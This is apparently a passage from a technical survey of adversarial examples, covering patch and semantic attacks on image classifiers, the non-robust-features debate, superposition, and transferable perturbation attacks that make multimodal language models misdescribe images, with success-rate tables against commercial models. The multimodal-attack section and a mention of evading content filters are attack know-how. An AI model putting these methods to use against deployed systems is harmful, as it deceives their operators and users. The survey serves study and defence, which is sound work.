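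Patches trained on a group of other networks sometimes worked on ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable share produced an average confidence in the target class above 0.1. That is a low threshold for an attack, but ordinary photographs of the target class did far worse as patches.

### From a suspected association to a working error

When a patch containing coloured circles works, the circles might be incidental, and the effect might come from a faint pattern that nobody notices. Explanations based on the circles, such as that the network takes a bee with coloured balls for a fly, are easy to invent.

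Casper and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the patch with a photograph of a real object. One such object was the traffic light that made the network classify a bee as a fly. It has coloured circles but none of the patch's optimised detail, so it should have had no effect if a hidden pattern had been responsible. They ran the same test with elephants after noticing blue in the patches that made the network classify Indian elephants as African ones. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant caused the same error.

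These copy/paste tests are stricter than the checks most explanations of neural networks get, because the explanation has to predict a new mistake. A simpler tool would probably have missed this mistake, since the researchers found little sign of traffic lights when they generated images to excite the "fly" class by itself. The circles apparently count towards "fly" only when the picture already contains something like a bee, and Casper and colleagues had trained their patches on pictures of bees.

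The tests establish that the false association exists and that a person can exploit it, but they don't show how common the mistake is. For most of the class pairs, the researchers allowed themselves up to ten candidate objects. They then pasted the chosen object into 50 photographs and presented the six in which confidence in the target class rose most. The image of a bee that the network classified as a fly with 97% confidence comes from a set selected this way. Calculating how often the mistake occurs would require the results for the other 44 photographs.

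### Changing one meaningful property

A patch adds an object to the scene. Semantic attacks alter a property of what is already in it, such as the thickness of a pen stroke or the width of a smile. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. They trained it so that each number in the code controls one property and leaves the others mostly alone. The attack shifts a single number:

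$$x' = D(z_1, \ldots, z_i + \Delta z, \ldots, z_n)$$

The code for handwritten digits had 20 numbers, and the researchers could use 11 of them, including ones for thickness, rotation and horizontal scale. Faces were too complicated for so short a code, so the researchers used 256 grids of 64 × 64 numbers and picked out four of them, for lighting, smile, beard and age.

The attacker in this setting knows roughly what data the classifier trained on but can't look inside it. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if at least 10% of the values tried for a property caused an error and the picture stayed similar enough to the original. By this standard, changing a single preset property succeeded more than 80% of the time, and when the attacker could choose any property, the rate reached 100%. Random changes to an ordinary code, in which properties are tangled together, never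 succeeded. The 10% rule accounts for much of this difference, because the older attacks look for only one small change that works.

The quality of the altered images was uneven. On a structural similarity scale where 100 means identical, the digits averaged about 82 and the faces about 31. A score as low as 31 means that other parts of the face changed along with the smile.

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, left it to the optimiser to decide which properties should change. They cut the decoder in two, $D = D_2 \circ D_1$, and added a perturbation $p$ at the cut:

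$$\min_{p}\; \mathrm{dist}(x', x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \text{ wrong}, \qquad x' = D_2\left(D_1(z_0) + p\right)$$

The search starts on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. To make the classifier label a dog as broccoli, the search starts with a picture of broccoli and gradually changes it towards the picture of the dog, stopping before the label changes. Halfway through, the image looks like a dog made of broccoli. By the end, it looks close to the original dog, with slightly greener colours and a different fur texture.

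The perturbation's effect depends heavily on where the decoder is cut. Near the start of the decoder, the perturbation changed the colour of a bird's chest or the whole background. Two layers later, most of that structure was gone and the perturbation was close to pixel noise. Perturbations can therefore be more or less semantic, and Čermák and Adam chose a layer in between for their main pictures.

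Every picture this search produces must be misclassified to satisfy the search's constraint, so a success rate would be meaningless. A more useful measure is how much the picture had to change. On digits, the changes were about twice as large in Euclidean distance as those of a standard pixel attack. The ranking reversed when the researchers instead minimised the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness would have to be shifted and how far. By that measure, their changes came to 0.08 and the pixel attack's to 1.77. The attack still worked against a classifier hardened by adversarial training, but the changes had to be about 50% larger in Euclidean distance.

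Wang and colleagues' method gives the attacker more control than Čermák and Adam's, because the attacker knows in advance what will change. Čermák and Adam's method works on ordinary photographs, although they picked their ImageNet animals by hand and the decoder can produce only the kinds of pictures it has learned to represent.

### Does a visible change count?

Researchers who define adversarial examples by a small perturbation norm will object to most of these examples. They would say that a bee with a traffic light pasted on it is a different picture, and that it is unsurprising for networks to make mistakes on strange pictures.

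The reply is that keeping the norm small was only meant to ensure that the correct answer stays the same, so the limit isn't needed where people can check this directly, as with the bee. Casper and colleagues add that visible deception works in nature, where the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings stun its predators, and that it already happens online. People have inserted smaller images into pornographic ones to get them past content filters, and an attacker has no reason to be subtle when a filter runs without a human reviewer.

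This seems right for the bee, but less so for some of the generated patches. One patch had "pufferfish" as its target and was disguised as a crane. The network classified it as a crane when it filled the whole frame, and Casper and colleagues also saw a crane, but they admit that the colours and markings resemble a pufferfish too. Those markings may be what remains visible when the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph. The researchers concede that a patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it looks like its target. But they say that the disguise is usually much more prominent than the target, and that it is far easier to find a pufferfish in a picture after being told to look for one.

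The objection is strongest for altered digits. Wang and colleagues describe thinning or bending a 7 until the classifier labels it a 1, and they hope for changes that would fool a person as well. But if people also see a 1, the classifier has made no mistake. A similarity score can't determine whether the altered digit is still a 7, because a 7 and a 1 differ by one short stroke.

### Matching features in multimodal models

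The most capable attacks of 2025 and 2026 again use invisible changes and an objective very close to the one from 2016. They target multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a language model uses them to write its answer. Companies don't publish the encoders of their commercial models, so attackers develop their attacks on open ones, such as versions of CLIP, and hope they also work on the commercial models.

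Suppose the source picture is $x_s$ and the attacker wants the model to describe another picture, $x_t$. With $M$ open encoders $f_1, \ldots, f_M$ as substitutes, the core of the objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \left[1 - \cos\left(f_m(x_s + \delta),\, f_m(x_t)\right)\right]$$

where the weights $w_m$ set how much each encoder counts. The guide picture has become a target picture, and several networks have taken the place of one. Recent attacks also match the vectors that the encoders compute for small patches of the two pictures, because a single summary vector for each picture leaves out most of the detail.

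*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in May 2026, using three versions of CLIP as substitutes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five substitute encoders and tested 17 models, including five recent commercial ones added in August. Both papers used 1,000 pairs of pictures per model and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet classifiers. The model under attack described the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of about 0.5 or more counted as success.

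The table gives success rates in percent. M-Attack-V2 is an earlier feature-matching attack that both groups ran for comparison.

| Model | Tested by | M-Attack-V2 | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yuan and colleagues | 37.9 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jia and colleagues | 38.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jia and colleagues | 63.0 | 74.4 |
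| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yuan and colleagues | 64.5 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yuan and colleagues | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Jia and colleagues | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 55.3 | 81.2 |

The older attack scored almost the same in both papers on the two models that both tested, so the comparison between the newer attacks is probably fair. The October method is much stronger on GPT-5.4 and barely stronger on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models are not clearly safer. The October attack scored a little lower on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (75.6% against 82.2%), but a little higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (81.2% against 77.6%).

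Particular attacks do become less effective against newer models, however. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Yuan and colleagues measured its success rate at 23.4% on GPT-5.4 and 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6. FOA-Attack, also from 2025 and the method that Jia and colleagues directly built on, reached 27.3% and 51.3% on the same two models.

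These scores are mostly not weakened by the use of a language model as the judge. The weakest attacks in both papers scored between 0 and 2% on nearly every model, and a lenient judge would have scored them higher. The exception is Gemma 3 27B, where even the weak attacks scored between 9 and 16%, so the 28% that Yuan and colleagues report for their own attack on that model probably includes many accidental matches.

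Letting the model reason before answering barely changed the success rate, which went from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs when the model encodes the picture, before reasoning starts, and that reasoning can't recover what was lost.

Cleaning the image first weakens the attack somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six general-purpose treatments, from JPEG compression to a network trained to remove perturbations. On average these lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%, and the best lowered it to 58.7%. The 85.5% figure comes from a set of 100 image pairs that the researchers had also used to tune their settings. On the full 1,000 pairs, the success rate against the same six models was 75.0%, so the smaller set probably overstates the attack's success.

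All of these rates are for one request, a short description of the picture. They show that the model reports the wrong subject, but making it take a particular action or produce an exact sentence would be harder.

### Why features carry over better than labels

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported in 2016 that targeted attacks hardly transferred, meaning that a different network seldom gave the label the attacker wanted.

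The target label appeared at most 10% of the time even among that network's top five predictions. Images that raise a label's score on one network rely on whatever changes cross that network's decision boundary most easily, and another network's boundary is in a different place.

Internal features are a more promising target because networks that differ in their final layers may still have similar lower layers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) gives shared low-level representations as a motive for attacking intermediate layers. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first targeted attack to use this idea for transfer was the Activation Attack of 2019, which moved an image's features towards those of an image from the target class. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy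 to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), attacks on features were much more potent than attacks on the output layer in all three black-box settings tested.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that the best layers to target separate the classes well but do not correlate too closely with the output of the network the attacker controls. This fits the explanation, since features that follow one network's output too closely are likely to be specific to that network. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports that larger changes in the middle layers generally transfer better, though the 2023 work on perturbation decay adds that these changes are less effective when they deviate from the direction that increases the loss.

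An attack that matches features on only one network often fails to produce the intended answer on others. When Sabour and colleagues showed their altered pictures to other networks, 54% caused an error, but the wrong answer was usually not the guide image's class. Ten years later, Yuan and colleagues found the same weakness in a smaller test. Their success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini and 23% on Claude when they used one version of CLIP instead of three.

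They explain this by splitting the gradient into a part that other encoders would share and a part specific to the substitute encoder. Optimising against one encoder accumulates both parts. With several encoders, the encoder-specific parts tend to point in different directions and partly cancel, while the shared part adds up. Varying the picture during the search has a similar effect. When Jia and colleagues stopped changing the brightness and colour balance between steps, average success on their 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, about as much as when they stopped matching patches (69.2%). The resulting perturbation relies on weaknesses common to encoders that different organisations trained separately.

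## Non-robust features as a cause of vulnerability

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the weaknesses that separately trained networks share to their training data. They argued that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns to rely on these patterns as well as on features such as ears and tails. An attacker who reverses the patterns changes the classifier's answer, and the same attack often works on a second network because that network has learned many of the same patterns.

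The account of Ilyas and colleagues implies that attackers exploit features that also make the network accurate, so removing the vulnerability may reduce accuracy. Much earlier work treated adversarial examples as defects caused by overfitting to a limited sample or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. If these were the only causes, better training might remove adversarial examples without that loss.

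### Useful, robust and non-robust

Take a problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is again a function $f$ from images to numbers, here scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

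$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose cats (+1) and dogs (−1) differ in two independent measurements. Ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint texture averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, ear shape has a usefulness of 0.71 and the texture 0.89, so the texture is the better clue. If an attacker can move either measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of ear shape drops to 0.57 and that of the texture to −0.89, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal.

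If both measurements follow bell curves, the best classifier gives ear shape a weight of 1 and the texture a weight of 40. It is right 98.7% of the time on unmodified data and about 9% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only ear shape is right 84% of the time on unmodified data and 79% of the time under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general version of this example and proved that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A shift of 0.2 is four standard deviations of the texture but only a fifth of a standard deviation of ear shape, yet both shifts use the same amount of the perturbation budget. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the data were noisier than they are, which mostly reduces its reliance on the texture. People choose the budget, so whether a feature counts as robust depends partly on which changes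 they consider small.

### Training on wrong labels

The definitions don't establish that real photographs contain such features, or that networks use them. The main evidence comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and use PGD to find a perturbation, with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, that makes the network give that class.
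3. Label the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels, then test it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

The researchers ran one version with target classes chosen at random and another in which the target was always the next class in the list, so that every bird was relabelled "cat" and every cat "deer". They also used a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, and allowed larger changes to each picture. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test pictures, in percent.

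| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs and a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

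The 43.7% accuracy is surprising because a person who learned from that training set would call birds cats and get every test picture wrong. The new network made this kind of mistake for 16.2% of test pictures, giving the next class in the list, but it gave the correct class far more often, although it had never seen a correctly labelled picture. Only the perturbations connected the label "cat" with real cats, so a perturbation towards "cat" must contain something that ordinary photographs of cats also contain. If it had exploited only a quirk of the first network, learning that quirk would not have helped the new network classify real photographs.

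A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations using an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile patterns, the new network learned the visible content instead. It gave the next class for 65.5% of test pictures and the correct class for 5.8%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 62.0% accuracy when the targets were random and 33.4% when the target was the next class.

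Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the next-class pictures. Attacks made on the ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these pictures.

### Could the visible content explain it?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation may slightly change robust features too. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate the problem with a feature equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can move by 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, a weak but correct clue to the label. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, the average after the attack is −0.9, so the label "cat" becomes associated with values that indicate dogs.

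Goh measured the leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random-target pictures, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the next-class pictures. The 63.3% result therefore overstates the accuracy that non-robust features alone can give, possibly by a lot, since more complex robust features could leak more. The 43.7% result doesn't have this problem, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

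Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the labels in the relabelling experiment leak information about the network that produced them, and that the experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images, with the first network's wrong labels and no perturbations, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

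Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the description but not the conclusion. A network that labels a horse on green grass "frog" has learned that frogs often appear against green, and a second network can learn this association from the mistake. Imitating the first network helps the second on new photographs only if the features it learns are useful. This account seems better, particularly because some adversarial examples also get their wrong labels from a trained network, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing.

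### Errors that carry no useful pattern

Those examples come from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network but that ten others, with the same design and different random starts, still classified correctly. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on its target 98.6% of the time, but it made a freshly trained network predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time. The corresponding transfer rate for ordinary PGD was 52.1%.

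Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. With his perturbations, the new network assigned 2.5% of test pictures to the correct class and 75.9% to the next class. With ordinary PGD under the same limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. In the original experiment, training on ordinary perturbations made the network rely more on the fragile patterns than on the visible content, but Nakkiran's results show that this does not always happen.

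Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Every picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on nearly every test picture after a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

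Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and the original paper includes a footnote to that effect. They claimed that fixing the bugs would still leave a network vulnerable through its useful features. It therefore matters what proportion of adversarial examples comes from bugs and what proportion from features, and the 2019 exchange didn't settle this.

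Crawford and colleagues estimated the proportions with a measure based on transfer. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities into $\tilde f$. For a picture $x$ of class $y$ and an altered version $x'$ that the attacked network assigns to class $t$, they calculated

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\right)}{d_{y,t}}$$

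The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The denominator $d_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs as much as replacing the picture with one from another class would. A value near 0 means it hardly affected the copies, so the weakness is specific to one network.

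For CIFAR-10 networks, the table gives the percentage of successful attacks with a value below 0.10, which are the likely bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
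| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

In a network with ordinary training, bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful perturbations and almost absent at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Removing them doesn't help much. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but at 5/255 robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The average perturbation needed to change the shared features was also unchanged, at 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. This is what Engstrom and colleagues' reply would predict.

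Because the four networks have the same design, they may share a quirk of that design, which the measure would count as a feature of the data. This is a real possibility, since Sabour and colleagues were able to move the activations of untrained networks. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment using examples built to leave the copies' answers unchanged, accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the next class. Low values therefore do seem to identify perturbations that a network can learn little from. The researchers expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum, so the 0.10 threshold is only a convenient cutoff.

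### Is the definition too loose?

Nakkiran called the formal definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features. For example, a feature could be the sum of ear shape and a quantity that is always close to zero in real pictures but that an attacker can easily make large. This sum predicts the label as well as ear shape does, but a small perturbation ruins the prediction, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though the added quantity predicts nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a similar construction.

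Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out as the explanation. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part. The new network would then associate the visible ears with the wrong class and do badly on the test set, but it did well. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, and a better definition is still missing.

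### Shapes that people can recognise

Ilyas and colleagues described the fragile patterns as incomprehensible to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that the patterns seem incomprehensible partly because people look at one network at a time. For each of 200 photographs, they made perturbations using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the picture, then averaged all 2,700. The average often showed the outline of the object in the photograph, with its brightness reversed. People who saw only these averages, magnified for display, picked the right class from a list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

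The shapes matter to the attack. When the researchers kept only the part of each averaged perturbation that lay on the object, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the background part, which covered a larger area, accuracy fell only to between 61% and 69%.

Menn and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation towards "cat" contains faint but recognisable parts of a cat, a new network could learn to recognise cats from it. However, the 80.7% comes from untargeted attacks, which mostly weaken what is already in the picture, while the relabelling experiment used targeted ones. For targeted attacks, they show a Siamese cat gaining a tiger's stripes and a hen gaining a larger, redder crest. They chose closely related classes because the added features tend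 to cancel out when the classes are very different. A recognisable pattern can still be non-robust, since the definition depends only on whether a small perturbation can reverse it.

### Other ways of learning

A pattern might be useful only to a network that learns from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this using CIFAR-10 pictures reconstructed to contain only the features that a supervised network used. One set came from an ordinary network and so contained non-robust features, and the other came from an adversarially trained network. They trained new networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training, and the other three used no labels and had the network match different views of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure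 how well its activations separated the classes.

They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures, and took the lowest of the four results. The robust set scored 0.791 and the non-robust set 0.307. From this they concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning and capture little about what a picture shows.

The result narrows the claim more than it refutes it. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed the vulnerability to supervised learning, and patterns taken from a supervised network are a poor test of what other methods would find in the original photographs. Taking the lowest of four scores is also a demanding standard. Still, the result is evidence against calling the patterns "real" in any sense beyond their correlation with labels.

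Li, Wang and colleagues also questioned the robust set. Ilyas and colleagues had originally reported that a network trained normally on this set kept 48% accuracy under a Euclidean budget of 0.25, compared with 4% for a network trained on the original pictures. They took this as evidence that changing the data alone can make a network more robust. Most of the benefit disappears under larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that over 90% of the successful attacks at that budget had values above 0.10 on their measure, which suggests that fragile features had returned to the supposedly robust pictures.

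### Medical images

In 2026, Mouton and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, including CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound and tissue slides, with a budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used only random target classes, so Goh's leak probably accounts for some of this accuracy.

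They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for tissue slides and retinal scans. The altered images have blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| Tissue slides, altered | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9 | 72.6 |
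| Retinal scans, altered | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Under deliberate attack, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to almost zero on all five sets, while the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%. The fragile patterns thus appear to add several points of accuracy when new images resemble the training images, and to reduce it by much more when they don't. The exception was pneumonia, where adversarial training did not give the best results on altered images. The damage to the images was artificial, and Mouton and colleagues didn't train the ordinary networks to handle it. Doing so might have narrowed the gap. Images from a different scanner in another hospital would be a more realistic test.

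### Photographs that nobody has altered

A feature that is useful on average can still point to the wrong class for some pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for photographs on which non-robust features mislead a network without any attacker, by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

| | Adversarially trained network right | Adversarially trained network wrong |
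|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary network right** | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| **Ordinary network wrong** | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The 2,140 pictures in the lower left cell, 4.3% of the total, form the "Jammed Set". The share ranged from 4.3% to 5.0% for six such pairs of networks. The upper right cell has 5,002 pictures, more than twice as many, so on balance the ordinary network's extra features still help it.

To test whether fine detail caused the errors, the researchers filtered it out of the pictures. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed pictures correctly, while its accuracy on the 33,071 pictures that both networks had got right fell to 85.1%. Next, the researchers transplanted the fine detail of jammed pictures onto pictures from that larger group. The ordinary network gave the same wrong answer as it had for the jammed picture in only 0.17% of cases, which suggests that the detail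 causes the error only in combination with the rest of its own picture. This test was demanding, though, because the receiving pictures contained enough clear evidence for both networks to classify them correctly.

Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 pictures out of the Jammed Set and 873 others into it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small changes redistribute this kind of error without reducing it.

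Selection could produce much of this pattern. The ordinary network gets every jammed picture wrong by definition, so any change to the pictures can only raise its accuracy on them. Two networks trained in the same way also disagree about some borderline pictures, and a slight crop would move those pictures in and out of such a set. The ordinary network's average confidence on the jammed pictures was only 52%, which fits this explanation. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the Jammed Set comes from non-robust features, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their filtering results make it plausible that fine detail causes some of these errors, but the 4.3% is better read as an upper limit for this pair of networks.

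### How networks store the patterns

All of this evidence concerns a network's inputs and outputs. The formal definition treats a feature as a function of the image, regardless of whether the network stores each pattern in its own direction or mixes many patterns together. Ilyas and colleagues equate a network's features with the activations of its second-to-last layer, which is convenient because the final scores are weighted sums of these activations. However, a single activation may respond to several unrelated patterns.

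*Feature Purification* (2020) similarly criticizes earlier theory for not explaining, in terms of hidden layers, how adversarial training changes the features a network learns or why attacks transfer between independently trained networks. The way a network stores patterns could also be a source of weakness. If two patterns share part of a direction, an attacker might disturb the network's reading of one by changing the other, even if neither is fragile in the data. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) replaces "features", the word Ilyas and colleagues used in their title, with the name of this rival explanation.

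## Interference between features that share dimensions

A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions. An attacker can therefore shift the measured value of one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it, even if each of those features is a reliable predictor.

### More features than dimensions

Networks often have more features to represent than dimensions to hold them. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard photo classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. The language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 activations. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap. It can hold vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles,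 which makes superposition practical.

Suppose each feature direction $v_i$ has length 1 and the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading feature $j$ means taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i) = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The reading should be $a_j$, the strength of feature $j$. Every other active feature adds interference equal to its own strength times its overlap with $v_j$. In the earlier example of fur and ears, whose directions overlap by 0.6, the reading along the fur direction is the amount of fur plus 0.6 times the amount of ears. A different reading vector could remove the ears' contribution, because two features fit into two dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear readings can remove the interference for every feature.

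Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed when a network accepts this cost. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^\top W x + b\right)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

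In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and directions further apart overlap by −0.81. If one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two features read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings but also lowers the true reading to 0.69. This can fail when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, but if each feature is independently present 10% of the time, that happens for only 1% of inputs.

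An attacker can produce the rare combinations deliberately. Elhage and colleagues compare the weights that determine the first feature's reading with and without superposition. Without it, the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With it, they are something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. Suppose the feature has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 other features. An attacker who can change every input by up to η can then shift the reading by up to η × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 11η, compared with η if there were no overlap. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, the overlap increases the maximum shift by a factor of only about 1.4. Small changes add up here as they do in the weighted sum with 3,072 terms, except that 100 of the 101 weights are nonzero only because the features share dimensions.

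In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks to change an input by up to 10% of the average input's Euclidean length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, but they sketched a "superposition maximalist stance", which predicts, among other things, that robust networks represent fewer features and perform worse.

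### Four classes in two dimensions

A network with four classes and two dimensions is small enough to follow a complete attack by hand. The input is four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each the amount of evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network assigns the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and uses these directions both to write the evidence into its activations and to read the scores from them. The activations are $(x_1 - x_3,\; x_2 - x_4)$, and the four scores are $x_1 - x_3$, $x_2 - x_4$, $x_3 - x_1$ and $x_4 - x_2$. Evidence for class 3 therefore lowers the score for class 1, and evidence for class 4 lowers the score for class 2.

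The attacker adds 0.03 × (−1, 1, 1, −1) to the evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0).

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
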